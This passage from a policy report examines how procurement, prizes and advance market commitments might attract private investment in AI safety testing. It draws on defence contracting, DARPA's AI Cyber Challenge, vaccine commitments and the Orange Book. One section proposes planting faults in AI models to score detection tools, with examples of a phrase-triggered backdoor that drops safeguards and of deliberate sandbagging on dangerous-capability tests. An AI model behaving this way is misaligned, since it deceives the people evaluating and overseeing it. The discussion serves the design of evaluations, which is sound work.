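Several patterns in the dissertation are consistent with this. Research contracts led companies with above-median sales for their industry to publish more scientific papers, but had no such effect on smaller companies, which are less likely to be able to make the product. Contracts from the Army, Navy and Air Force, which each made at least half of their production purchases without competition, also increased papers. Contracts from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research but buys almost no finished products without competition, did not. Companies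 that won a research contract were also more likely to receive a production contract without competition soon afterwards, whereas winning a grant made no clear difference.

The comparison with DARPA is probably the most informative, because DARPA also pays for ambitious research and differs mainly in what it can buy afterwards. But the agencies also fund different projects and choose different firms. Large companies have more laboratories and win more contracts of every kind, so their response could reflect their size rather than an implicit promise.

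The paper also models why a government would make such a promise. Suppose the government offers a research prize of $40 million and expects to pay $100 million for production. If it gives the production contract to the research winner, and the winner can make the product itself, the winner can bid against the other manufacturers and bring the price down to $94 million. The government can then cut the research prize to $34 million, because the winner makes up the $6 million on production.

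In this example the government saves $6 million, but the winner does the same amount of research as before. The apparent crowding in is a change in who pays for the research at the start. In the model, the government gains nothing from combining the contracts if the winner has no production capability. An agency that wants more or better AI tests, not just cheaper ones, would have to put the saving back into the prize.

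### Separating research from production

Since the 1980s the US government has increasingly bought research and production separately. The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 made open competition the general rule, with exceptions for some follow-on contracts. The Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994 directed agencies to prefer products already on the commercial market.

Production contracts awarded without competition fell from 57% of contract money in 1980 to 34% in 2020, according to Cioaca, and research contracts fell from 13% to 8%. The share going to companies that publish no science rose from 6% in 1980 to 42% in 2015. Belenzon and Cioaca conclude that research contracts now attract less company research than they once did, and Cioaca says the effect was stronger before the mid-1990s.

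This is plausible, since a company has less reason to invest in winning a research contract if it must then compete again for the purchase. But most of the dissertation's evidence is about what the government bought and from whom. For example, a company's stock of scientific papers became a weaker predictor of the contracts it won. That suggests a smaller reward for doing science, but it doesn't measure how much company money a research contract attracted before and after the reforms.

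Companies were also retreating from science for other reasons. Research, as opposed to development, fell from 31% of business research and development in 1986 to 20% in 2015, according to the working paper, which suggests that the procurement reforms may have contributed. It is equally possible that the decline reduced companies' response to research contracts.

Separating the contracts may also have made it harder to turn research into products. Agencies cancelled or reduced 3% of contract commitments in 2001 and 5% in 2020, and the increase was larger in industries with more competitive production contracts. Cioaca interprets this as a sign of failed projects, although agencies also release leftover money when they close a successful contract.

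There were good reasons for the reforms. Open competition can lower prices, and it gives firms that haven't worked for the government before a chance to sell. Guaranteed demand favours large companies that can do everything themselves, and it protects the winner from competition when the government spends most. An agency that promised an AI testing firm the follow-on purchase would face the same trade-off.

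### Other estimates

Cioaca also summarises three studies that found crowding in. Slavtchev and Wiederhold (2016) compared American states and found that private research rose when the government shifted its purchases from low-tech to high-tech industries. Moretti and colleagues studied public research funding at 12,539 French firms, using changes in defence funding as an instrument. Howell and colleagues studied Air Force competitions and found that winners of the open competitions were more likely to raise venture capital, a form of private money from outside the firm.

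Wallsten's small-business study, by contrast, found crowding out.

| Study | Public money | Where and when | Company research per extra public dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lichtenberg, working paper | Competitive federal contracts | 187 US companies, 1979–84 | +$0.42 |
| Lichtenberg, 1988 article | Competitive federal contracts | 169 US companies, 1979–84 | +$0.54 |
| Belenzon and Cioaca, working paper | Federal research contracts | Listed US companies, 1980–2015 | +$0.47 |
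| Cioaca, dissertation | Federal research contracts | Listed US companies, 1980–2015 | +$0.53 |
| Slavtchev and Wiederhold | Purchases shifted from low-tech to high-tech industries | US states, 1999–2009 | +$0.21 |
| Moretti and colleagues | Research grants and contracts | French firms, 1980–2015 | +€0.85 per euro |
| Wallsten | Small-business research awards | Small US firms | Almost −$1 |

The positive figures measure the effects of different kinds of spending, so they are not interchangeable. Lichtenberg's studies use competitive contracts, which include some production, while Belenzon and Cioaca use contracts for research alone. Slavtchev and Wiederhold look at existing spending that moves from one industry to another, with no increase in the total.

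The French result also counts against the idea that crowding in depends on a later purchase. It covers grants, which carry no promise of a purchase, as well as contracts, yet the effect is larger than in the American studies. Public money could attract company research in other ways, for instance by paying for a laboratory that the company then uses for its own projects, so crowding in is not by itself evidence of guaranteed demand.

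Howell and colleagues have the cleanest method for their question, since they compared firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost. But firms that raised venture capital did not necessarily spend it on the tool the government wanted. The firms in both their study and Wallsten's were also small. Small firms may have too little cash to match the government's money, and few of the Navy's research contests led to a delivery contract that would reward them for doing so.

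### AI companies with commercial customers

The defence evidence comes mostly from companies that sell little to the government. Federal contracts averaged just 3% of sales in Cioaca's data, and only 77 of the 4,520 companies received a quarter or more of their sales from the government. A large commercial market therefore doesn't by itself make an AI developer unlike the companies studied.

Research contracts also increased the kinds of papers that companies had little commercial reason to produce, including those that competitors' patents cited but the company's own patents did not. This effect would be most useful for AI safety because developers similarly have little commercial reason to produce shared safety tests, which also help their rivals.

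The follow-on purchase is harder to reproduce for AI tests. Weapons are expensive to make in quantity, so the government's production contracts are much larger than its research contracts. An AI test costs little to reuse, so a larger follow-on contract would have to pay for continuing work, such as replacing leaked questions and testing each new model. A government institute that funds research on AI tests but has no budget for this continuing work is in much the same position as DARPA. To guarantee demand, it needs another agency to commit to the purchase.

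Specialist testing firms are at less of a disadvantage here than small weapons firms, because a firm that designs an AI test can usually run it, while one that designs a new missile may have no factory to build it. But the testing firm may lack access to the models it needs to test and the money to wait for the follow-on contract.

A developer that sells mainly to commercial customers would recover little of its research spending through overhead, because it has few cost-reimbursement contracts to charge it to, and a fixed-price sale to an agency doesn't reimburse research separately. If such a company invested in safety tests to win a government contract, nearly all of the money would be its own, so it would need a larger expected profit than a defence contractor would to justify the investment.

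Lichtenberg's third condition may be the hardest to meet. A developer can build an impressive test cheaply because it has its own models, computing power and staff. A more skilled independent assessor may have to pay for access, and could submit a weaker proposal for that reason alone. An agency could reduce this problem by giving all bidders the same access to models and computing power, while still requiring them to pay for the rest of their work.

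## Prizes and advance purchase commitments

Defence contractors often must guess whether a larger purchase will follow their research. Prizes and advance market commitments reduce that guesswork because the government announces the reward before the work starts. But the government must then specify in advance what it will pay for, and an AI safety test is harder to describe than a spacecraft or a vaccine.

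### How a prize attracts more than it pays out

In the contest model, firms that at least break even on average can't spend more in total than the contract is worth to the winner. Prize organisers often claim that entrants spent many times the purse, which is consistent with the model if entrants also compete for other benefits. The winner may attract customers or investors, and the losers may gain skills and publicity.

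Suppose a government offers a $1 million prize for an AI testing tool, and the winner would also earn $4 million in profit from other customers. Ten equally able firms enter, and each gains experience and publicity worth $300,000 whatever the result. Each firm's expected benefit is one-tenth of $5 million plus $300,000, or $800,000. Together, the ten firms could therefore spend up to $8 million, eight times the prize, without expecting a loss. If each spent $800,000, the winner would end up $4.5 million ahead and the other nine would each lose $500,000.

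Overconfidence can push the total even higher. If every firm believed it had a one-in-five chance, each would be willing to spend up to $1.3 million, and together they would lose $5 million.

The government pays $1 million in both cases, and nothing if no entry is good enough. *Managing Innovation Prizes in Government* (Kay, 2011) describes this as shifting development risk to the entrants.

The other rewards also affect how large a prize has to be. The National Research Council's *Concerning Federally Sponsored Inducement Prizes in Engineering and Science* (1999) advises larger purses for goals further from existing market opportunities. Kay reports that some experts recommend a purse of a quarter to a third of the expected development cost, which assumes that entrants can recover the rest elsewhere. A tool that checks whether AI models help people make chemical weapons has few potential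 customers, so a purse of that size might attract only firms already building one.

### The Ansari X Prize

The best-known claim about entrants' spending is that the 26 teams competing for the $10 million Ansari X Prize invested over $100 million in total. The figure comes from *Launching A Brand New $2 Billion Private Space Industry*, by XPRIZE, the foundation that ran the contest. The prize was for the first private crewed spacecraft to reach an altitude of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. Scaled Composites, an aircraft design company with money from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, won it in 2004.

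Kay gives the same figure, but he took it from a 2004 document by the foundation. An article in Machine Design that presents the foundation's view puts the amount at "nearly" $100 million, and none of these figures is an independent count.

The winner spent $26 million according to Machine Design and about $30 million according to Kay. For the total to reach $100 million, the other 25 teams must have spent an average of almost $3 million each. That is possible, but Kay found that only three of the 26 teams made any kind of test flight, and only the winner attempted the prize. The foundation also has an interest in a large number. On its page about the contest, it credits the contest with a commercial space industry that it values at $469 billion in two places and $496 billion in a third.

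Other prizes have similar ratios of spending to prize money. Kay cites an estimate that a $2 million NASA prize for lunar landers led to $20 million of research. Masten Space Systems, one of its two winners, spent about $2.5 million to win $1.15 million. Nine teams spent several hundred thousand dollars on the $25,000 Orteig Prize for a non-stop flight between New York and Paris, according to Philanthropy Roundtable. But people tend to calculate these ratios for prizes that succeeded, and to count all spending, including what the teams would have spent anyway. Scaled Composites later signed a $250 million contract to build spacecraft for Virgin Galactic. A company that could foresee such a customer might have built a spacecraft without the prize.

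### Evidence from farm machinery

*Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) provides better evidence that prizes lead to additional work. It covers the competitions that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held at its annual shows between 1839 and 1939. Inventors entered 15,032 machines and implements, and the society made 1,986 awards. The society chose the technologies it wanted to improve and published its list of prizes a year before each show.

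The researchers compared these lists with a database of more than 900,000 British patents. They sorted the inventions into 12 categories and checked whether a category had more entries and patents in years when it had more prizes. They also counted patents whose owners had paid a £50 fee to keep them in force, since owners were less likely to pay for a worthless patent.

From 1856 to 1872, the society rotated its prizes among three groups of machinery on a fixed three-year schedule, so it offered prizes for harvesting machines regardless of how much inventors were already working on them. The comparison would be misleading if the society had instead chosen fields where inventors were already busy. Brunt and colleagues found that prizes increased both entries and patents, and that the effects of cash prizes and the gold medal were even larger in the rotation years.

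Inventors might also have neglected other machines to work on the ones with prizes. The 2011 paper found no significant switching between categories and concluded that switching could not explain the increase. The abstract of a later version, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012), attributes part of the increase to switching. The prizes therefore probably produced some additional invention. How much additional money they drew in is unknown, because the study measures patents and entries, and only about a fifth of the entries had patents.

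The society's gold medal had the largest effect, presumably because it was good advertising. Cash was less of an attraction, as the average award was about a third of the price of a single machine, even before counting the cost of developing it. A small AI testing firm might also value a government's endorsement as advertising, if buyers trusted the government's judges.

The society spent a lot of money to earn trust in its judging. Its engineers tested reapers on working farms, and one of them invented an instrument to measure how hard a horse had to pull each plough. In 1877 the judges withheld the gold medal for a sheaf-binding machine because no entry worked well enough, and awarded it to an improved machine the following year. By 1878 the trials cost about £2,000 a year, while the average prize was then about £50. The cost of the trials was a major reason the society later cut back its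 competitions.

### Running a modern prize

Murray, Stern and colleagues (2012), in *Grand Innovation Prizes*, studied a more recent contest, the Progressive Automotive X Prize, which offered $10 million for highly efficient cars. They watched the contest, interviewed and surveyed people, and compared what they saw with economic theory and policy documents. They found that specifying the winning car was more complicated than the theory assumed, that incentives such as patents played a different role, and that other writers had overlooked the difficulty of running the contest. Because they studied only one prize, they could identify these problems but couldn't measure how much research the prize caused.

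There is little other evidence. Rethink Priorities, a research group that advises philanthropists, found few quantitative studies of whether prizes increase innovation. Challenge Works (2026), which runs prizes and is enthusiastic about them, describes the evidence on additionality as "still emerging", partly because prizes differ in ways that make them hard to compare.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

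The AI Cyber Challenge is probably the closest existing precedent for a prize for AI safety tests. DARPA ran it from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a US health research agency. Teams had to build AI systems that could find and repair security flaws in software without human help. The challenge dealt with flaws in software rather than in AI models, but tools that search for hidden flaws in either have much in common.

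#### The rules and the money

DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) set out three rounds of prizes totaling $29.5 million. In the first, small businesses wrote papers of up to 20 pages describing the systems they planned to build, and seven of them won $1 million each. The top seven teams in the semifinal won $2 million each, and the top three in the final shared $8.5 million. To win money in the later rounds, a team also had to beat the best publicly available technology and agree to release its system as open-source software.

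Combining the prize amounts with DARPA's lists of winners gives the following totals, in millions of dollars.

| Team | Paper, March 2024 | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | – | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Trail of Bits | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Theori | – | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Shellphish | 1 | 2 | – | 3 |
| Lacrosse | 1 | 2 | – | 3 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 1 | 2 | – | 3 |
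| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | – | 2 | – | 2 |
| Three other small businesses | 3 | – | – | 3 |
| All teams | 7 | 14 | 8.5 | 29.5 |

DARPA called all of these payments prizes, but the $7 million in the first column was push funding, because the firms received it for a plan. In early versions of the rules, DARPA called this the "Funded Track" and linked it to the Small Business Innovation Research program, which also runs the Navy's contests. The other $22.5 million was pull funding, although the semifinal prizes also served partly as push funding, since they rewarded a working system and gave the finalists money to spend on the next one.

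Four of the seven small businesses that won money for their papers reached the final. Vumetric's *DARPA, ARPA-H award $14m to 7 AIxCC semifinalists, with a catch* (2024) reports that 42 teams took part in the semifinal. If all seven funded firms were among them, only three of the other 35 teams got through. The results can't show whether the judges chose the strongest firms or the money made them stronger. But the winner and the third-placed team received no upfront funding, so a programme that funded only the best proposals would have missed both.

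About 32 teams reached the semifinal but won nothing in any round, and they covered their own costs. Finalists covered anything they spent beyond their prizes. Team Atlanta included staff from Samsung Research, Georgia Tech and two Korean universities, and Samsung presumably paid its own people. The prize totals don't show how much private money the teams spent, so we can't tell whether the contest attracted more private money than it paid out.

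The entrants also faced some risk from DARPA, because its rules made every prize subject to the availability of funds and let the agency change the terms without notice.

#### What the AI developers gave

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for their models for the final, or $50,000 per team, according to DARPA (2025). These three companies and Microsoft had each contributed $5,000 per team for the semifinal. The credits for the final total $1.05 million, less than 4% of the prize money, and presumably cost the developers less than their face value.

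The developers took part as suppliers. Companies that had a collaboration agreement with DARPA could not enter, so the prize money was no incentive to them. They may have wanted publicity or goodwill, or to see what the teams could do with their models. In a prize for AI safety tests, developers could likewise provide access while outside firms compete to build the tests.

#### Results and later use

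In the final, DARPA planted 63 flaws in real software. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams found 54 of the flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 repairs for these. Each task cost about $152 on average.

The teams found 37% of the planted flaws in the semifinal and 86% in the final, and the share they repaired rose from 25% to 68%. Part of this improvement must be due to the teams' work, but the language models they built on were also getting better, and the two rounds used different challenges. The percentages combine all the teams' results, so a customer who installed only one system should expect it to find fewer flaws.

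The scoring affected what the teams built. Repairing a flaw earned three times as many points as finding one, and some points declined with time. Trail of Bits (2025), the runner-up, noted that accuracy also counted and that teams had to prove a flaw existed. These rules discouraged teams from submitting long lists of guesses.

Four of the seven finalists released their systems on the day of the results, and *AIxCC* (2025), an episode of the podcast Voices from DARPA, indicates that all seven were available by that September. Anyone can therefore use or improve them, though the open-source rule makes it harder for the teams to sell what they built. People won't necessarily use the software just because it is free, and DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that integrated their technology into software for critical infrastructure. A government that wanted agencies to use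 a prize-winning AI test would probably have to budget for integration too.

### Prizes for testing AI itself

US officials have considered prizes for AI testing. NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* (2024) favoured more federal support for independent auditing and for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. It listed prizes and competitions as possible forms of support, alongside research funding, datasets and computing power. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for security flaws and other weaknesses. Neither document offered prize money for a testing tool, so neither gave companies an amount to weigh against the cost of developing one.

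### How an advance market commitment works

Unlike a prize, an advance market commitment pays out as customers use the product, so a product that meets the technical requirements earns little if nobody wants it. The Hamilton Project's *Prizes for Technological Innovation* (2023) treats the two as closely related because both set performance goals in advance.

*Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder, 2022) provided the first formal model of these commitments. In the model, the commitment solves a hold-up problem, because without it a donor would negotiate the price only after the vaccine company had paid for its research and factory.

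Suppose it costs $400 million to develop a vaccine and build the factory, and then $1 to make each dose. A poor country needs 100 million doses, and each is worth $8 to it. The doses bring $700 million of benefit after production costs, so the vaccine is worth the investment. But if the two sides bargain after the company has invested and split the difference, the price will be $4.50 and the company will earn only $350 million towards its $400 million investment, so it never makes the vaccine. If a donor guarantees $5.50 a dose in advance, the company earns $450 million and goes ahead, and the doses are still worth $250 million more to the country than their total price, whoever pays it.

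#### Price and quantity

Donors usually subsidize each dose until a fixed fund runs out, after which the company must keep selling at a low price. This limits what the donors spend, but it can encourage the company to build too small a factory. A $300 million fund that pays $3 a dose covers 100 million doses. A factory that makes 50 million doses a year would use up the fund in two years, and one that makes 10 million would take ten. The company collects $300 million either way, so it may choose the smaller factory because it is cheaper, leaving children to wait years for a vaccine that already exists.

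A supply commitment addresses this by making the company promise a certain number of doses a year in return for its share of the fund.

#### Near and distant technologies

The best design depends on how close the product is to being ready. If companies have almost finished it, the donor mainly needs to persuade them to build enough capacity, so a supply commitment is important. If nobody knows how to make it, the reward has to be large enough to pay for research that will often fail, and the donor knows much less about what would be a fair price or a realistic quantity.

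AI testing includes both near and distant technologies. A new set of chemistry questions is near, while a reliable test for whether a model is hiding its intentions is distant. Paying per copy, as vaccine commitments pay per dose, would suit software poorly because a second copy costs almost nothing. It would make more sense to pay for each test of a newly released model. Skilled staff and computing power would then limit supply, and a supplier might commit to testing, say, 20 new models a year, each within two weeks of receiving it.

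### The pneumococcal vaccine

The main real example of an advance market commitment is the one for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion, and the scheme began in 2009. The vaccine had to protect against particular strains common in poor countries. Manufacturers agreed to charge at most $3.50 a dose, and the fund paid them another $3.50 for each of the first doses they sold.

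Each manufacturer's share of the fund was proportional to the supply it committed to. The target was 200 million doses a year, so a company that promised 30 million a year received 15% of the money, or $225 million. In 2010, GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer each agreed to supply 30 million doses a year for ten years. At $3.50 a dose, $225 million covers about 64 million doses, roughly a fifth of the 300 million each had promised. The average price works out at $4.25 a dose.

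*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that companies had developed three vaccines and that more than 150 million children had received one, saving an estimated 700,000 lives.

It is much less clear how much of this the commitment caused. GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer had nearly finished their vaccines when the scheme began, and they could expect large sales in rich countries, so most of their research would have happened anyway. The 700,000 lives are an estimate of the vaccines' effect, and donors might have bought the vaccines without the scheme. The scheme's defenders argue that it increased supply to poor countries, where coverage rose faster than for the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on comparing two vaccines that also differed in other ways.

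Rethink Priorities lists other criticisms of the scheme, including its high cost, supply shortages, weak competition among manufacturers and the lack of incentives to transfer technology to companies in developing countries. It still thinks advance market commitments have a lot of potential and that more experience may resolve the problems.

The case is therefore better evidence that a commitment can expand the supply of a nearly finished product than that it can create a new one. For AI testing, it would offer more support for paying specialists to run existing tests on more models than for using a commitment to obtain tests that nobody yet knows how to build.

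### British AI chips

The UK government has since applied the idea to AI hardware. In November 2025 it announced an advance market commitment of up to £100 million for British companies that make AI chips, and promised to be their "first customer" once the chips met an agreed performance standard. Ministers compared the approach to the purchase of Covid vaccines.

An announcement of this kind is not yet a commitment in the economic sense, because a company can calculate how much to invest only once a contract fixes the standard, the price and the quantity, and binds the government to buy. The standard, at least, is fairly straightforward for chips. An engineer can measure how many calculations a chip performs per second and how much electricity it uses, and a chip that passes this year will pass the same test next year.

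### Why a safety test is harder to specify

A buyer of safety tests has three problems that a buyer of vaccines or chips mostly avoids.

Requirements for AI safety evaluations go out of date faster than requirements for vaccines. Donors could list the strains that a pneumococcal vaccine had to cover and expect the list to stay useful for years, even though bacteria change. A test that an agency specifies in January for a chatbot may be irrelevant by December to a system that works on its own for days. If the contract fixes the requirements, the government may have to buy something obsolete. If the government can change them, the supplier is exposed to hold-up.

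Developers can also train a model to pass a test if they know its questions, so the agency has to keep them secret, as Scale does with DualChem. But firms need to know what they are aiming for before they invest. The agency can publish the scoring rule and the kind of danger it is testing for while withholding the questions, although firms will then learn what they can about the questions from every result.

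The third problem is that when a supplier's test finds no faults, the model may be safe or the test may have missed them. Researchers can tell whether a vaccine works by comparing how many vaccinated and unvaccinated people fall ill. An AI test has no such outcome to compare with, because nobody has a list of a model's real faults.

### Paying for hidden faults

An agency can check whether a test catches faults by planting some, as DARPA did. It could prepare 100 AI models and train a fault into 40 of them. One might drop its safeguards whenever a request contains a particular phrase, for example, and another might perform below its true level on tests of dangerous abilities. Each firm would run its tool on all 100 models without knowing which were faulty.

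If the agency paid only for the faults that a tool found, the best strategy would be to flag every model. It should therefore subtract false alarms:

score = share of faulty models flagged − share of clean models flagged

A tool that flags everything or flags nothing scores zero. One that guesses at random also scores zero on average, but with these numbers luck could easily move its score by 0.1 or 0.2. The agency could therefore pay only for scores above 0.3.

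Suppose it pays $4 million multiplied by the score. The table compares four tools. The last two columns estimate each tool's value in ordinary use, per model tested, if one model in 100 had a fault of this kind and each false alarm cost $50,000 to investigate. The two columns use different values for the harm prevented by finding a real fault, $5 million and $20 million.

| Tool | Faults found, of 40 | False alarms, of 60 | Score | Payment | Value per model at $5 million a fault | Value per model at $20 million a fault |
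|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 30 | 6 | 0.65 | $2.6 million | $32,550 | $145,050 |
| Sensitive | 36 | 30 | 0.40 | $1.6 million | $20,250 | $155,250 |
| Flags everything | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 | $500 | $150,500 |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If each fault does $5 million of harm, the payment rule ranks the tools correctly. At $20 million, the sensitive tool is worth more than the cautious one but earns $1 million less. Flagging every model also becomes worthwhile, because faults that harmful justify investigating every model by hand. The agency could change the weights in the score to match the harm, but it would first need to know how common the faults are and how much harm they do, and nobody knows either for the most serious AI risks.

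Even the cautious tool would raise mostly false alarms in ordinary use. If ten of 1,000 models were faulty, it would flag seven or eight of those ten, along with 99 clean ones.

The payment also depends on luck. A tool that finds 75% of such faults on average would usually find between 25 and 35 of the 40, which changes the payment by up to $500,000 in either direction. Planting more faults would reduce this uncertainty, but each one costs money to make.

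#### Where the rule fails

The biggest weakness is that planted faults may not resemble natural ones. Training a fault into a model can leave traces, and a firm could win the prize with a tool that detects those traces but misses faults that arose by accident. The agency can also plant only the kinds of fault it has already thought of, so the rule gives firms no reason to look for new ones. In the AI Cyber Challenge, teams found 54 of 63 planted flaws. They also found 18 real flaws, but nobody knows how many they missed, so their success rate on real flaws is unknown.

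The "clean" models may also have real faults. If a tool finds one and flags the model, the rule counts this as a mistake and reduces the payment. DARPA avoided this problem by awarding points for real flaws as well as planted ones. That worked because a team can prove that a software flaw exists by triggering it. It is harder to prove that a model's answer is dangerous, or that the model meant to deceive, so an agency would need independent experts to settle disputes before it could pay.

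Mistakes in the agency's own records would matter too. DARPA first reported that it had planted 70 flaws in the final and later corrected this to 63, which raised the teams' success rate from 77% to 86%. If a contract based payment on the success rate, a correction of that size could cause a dispute over hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The agency would also need new faulty models for each round, because if it reused the old ones, it would be paying firms for remembering the faults. It would have to obtain suitable models from developers, employ people who could plant convincing faults, and keep those people away from the competing firms.

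## Computer security certification as a precedent

In the AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA paid teams to build tools that find flaws in software. Forty years earlier, the US Defense Department had tried to get computer companies to build secure software at their own expense by offering them the chance to sell it to the government. That earlier effort is probably the closest historical test of whether government purchasing can attract private investment in assurance.

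The department wanted computers that people with different security clearances could share without seeing one another's secrets. It paid for several research projects in the 1970s, but companies did not turn the results into products because they saw no commercial demand. The department thought it could not afford to develop the software itself. *New vistas on info-system security* (Ware, 1997) describes the bargain the two sides reached in late 1980. Companies would invest their own money in secure operating systems, the software that controls a computer and decides which programs can reach which files. The government would test the results free of charge, and suppliers could then sell agencies any product that passed, without further qualification.

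This bargain let companies compete for government sales, but it set no price or quantity and did not commit any agency to buy.

### The Orange Book

In August 1983, the Defense Department published its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book after the colour of its cover. NIST (1985) dates the final version to December 1985. The criteria sorted products into seven classes. The table gives the main requirement of each class and the number of evaluations between 1984 and 1998. Lipner (2015) provides these counts in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, and they include repeat evaluations of new versions of the same product.

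| Class | Main requirement | Evaluations completed |
|---|---|---|
| D | None | – |
| C1 | Users can control who reads their files | 1 |
| C2 | As C1, with stricter controls and a record of what each user does | 32 |
| B1 | Security labels on users and files, with rules that users can't override | 28 |
| B2 | As B1, with a clearly documented formal model of the security rules | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the design follows the model | 5 |
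| A1 | Mathematical proof, using approved software, that the design follows the model | 4 |

The most important step is from C2 to B1. In a C2 system, the owner of a secret file can share it with anyone. A B1 system has "mandatory" controls, which stop secret information from reaching a person without clearance even if the file's owner wants to send it. The Orange Book's designers expected companies to get existing products rated C2, add mandatory controls to reach B1, and then build the much more secure systems at B2 and above. They also expected commercial customers to want these systems.

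Even A1, the highest class, required proof only of the design. An early draft of the criteria included a higher class that required proof of the program itself, but the designers dropped it because researchers were making slow progress on such proofs.

The National Computer Security Center, which the Defense Department created within the National Security Agency (NSA) in 1981, ran the evaluations. Its teams of government employees and staff from federally funded research centres examined each product and decided which class it met. Suppliers paid no fee, and the testers did not depend on them for income.

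### What evaluation cost suppliers

Although the testing was free, taking part was expensive for suppliers. Most employed at least one person, and often a small team, to work on security and evaluation. They had to change their products, prepare documents and answer the evaluators' questions. Ware notes that nobody foresaw the cost of this preparation when the two sides made their bargain. Lipner describes "a great deal of investment" by suppliers and the government, but gives no total for either.

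Part of the cost came from disputes about what the Orange Book meant. Its authors had worked together for years and shared a vocabulary, but other people carried out the evaluations. The 1982 draft gave real products as examples for each class, including IBM's security software RACF for C2, but the authors removed these examples before publication. When IBM submitted RACF, it received only a C1, apparently because it didn't ensure that new files were free of leftover data from deleted ones. Lipner thinks IBM should have anticipated this problem, but he describes others that suppliers could hardly have predicted. A 1988 entry in the centre's online forum for evaluators and suppliers defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

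The documentation requirements grew in a similar way. The Orange Book required little design documentation at C2 and B1, but by the mid-1980s evaluators were insisting on much more because they couldn't understand the systems well enough to judge them without it. Suppliers hired people to write documents for the evaluators, which the suppliers' own engineers didn't use. The centre also kept adding guidance. NIST lists companion volumes on managing changes to a system, distributing it securely and running it, along with a questionnaire for suppliers.

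This resembles hold-up, although the evaluators were not trying to lower the price. Once a company had spent years on a product, it had little choice but to meet a new demand, because the evaluators had the final say.

#### Delays

The National Academies' *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*, which describes the market in 1990, reports that the centre completed about five evaluations a year. Many evaluators had little experience with complex systems, which slowed them down. Products took three to six years to develop and tended to be evaluated late in that period, so newer technology had often replaced them by the time they received a rating.

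Sybase's database shows how long a supplier could wait for a rating. The company began work on a B1-level product in 1985 and released it in February 1990. The centre could not rate the product because it had not yet finished its criteria for databases. The Air Force adopted the database anyway and was on course to use it for a full year before any evaluation results came out.

Evaluations for the highest classes took the longest. Blacker, a set of devices that protected a Defense Department network, received an A1 rating in 1991 after a five-year evaluation.

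### The VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment, a major computer manufacturer, spent most of the 1980s building a security kernel for its VAX computers that it hoped would earn an A1 rating. A security kernel is a core of software that checks every request for data. In principle, it should be small enough for people to analyse completely, but Digital's grew to almost 50,000 program statements.

Digital began planning the kernel in 1981 and had a research prototype running by 1984, but did not start full tests at customers' sites until late 1989. The tests went well and the engineers believed the kernel could earn its rating, but Digital cancelled it in 1990 without selling it.

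Lipner, the manager responsible for the cancellation, attributes it to an insufficient market and has given several more specific reasons. US export controls on systems rated B3 or A1 would have made sales difficult even to NATO allies. The kernel ran on hardware that was near the end of its life and slow for its price. To save time, Digital had left out support for Ethernet networking, and potential customers complained. The kernel was also designed for large shared computers, while customers were moving to individual workstations. Digital could have fixed some of these problems, but it did not expect to earn back the cost.

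Some of Lipner's colleagues thought there were enough customers, and a manager who cancels a project has a reason to describe its market as hopeless. But Honeywell had a similar experience with SCOMP, the first system to receive an A1 rating. The company sold fewer than 30 of the original version and never recovered its costs. When Honeywell redesigned SCOMP for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would expand the market by at most 5% over a B3 rating. The company stopped its work on mathematical proof and aimed for B3. IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system in the mid-1980s and then gave it to a security consultancy instead of continuing to sell it.

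All three companies spent their own capital on secure products, so the prospect of government sales did attract private money at first. The effort to reach a high rating increased the cost of development (C in the investment condition), and export controls reduced the profit from other customers (O). The long wait reduced the profit from both the government and other customers, because the product was out of date by the time it was ready.

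Digital's work was still of some use to the field. *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012) draws lessons from the project on access control, keeping a system small and verifying that it is secure. Digital earned no money from other people's use of those lessons.

### "C2 by '92"

Because few products were in the higher classes, the centre turned to a more modest goal, with the slogan "C2 by '92". Under a July 1987 government directive, federal agencies and their contractors had to have C2-level controls by 1992 on shared computers that held classified or sensitive information.

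This was a stronger incentive than the original bargain because it specified what agencies should buy. It also applied to the ordinary operating systems companies already sold. A supplier could get its standard product evaluated and sell the same version to everyone, whereas a B2 system was a separate product with few customers.

Lipner thinks that the directive worked, and the number of evaluations did grow. The following table groups his annual figures.

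| Years | C1 and C2 | B1 | B2 and above | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984–87 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| 1988–90 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| 1991–93 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 15 |
| 1994–95 | 9 | 12 | 7 | 28 |
| 1996–98 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 13 |

The timing makes the directive's effect less certain. The big increase came in 1994 and 1995, two years after the deadline, and most of it was above C2. The slow pace of evaluation can explain a delay, and a B1 product also met the C2 requirement. Repeated evaluations also inflate the B1 figures. But the table can't show how many of these products companies would have submitted without the directive.

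#### Agencies that bought unrated products

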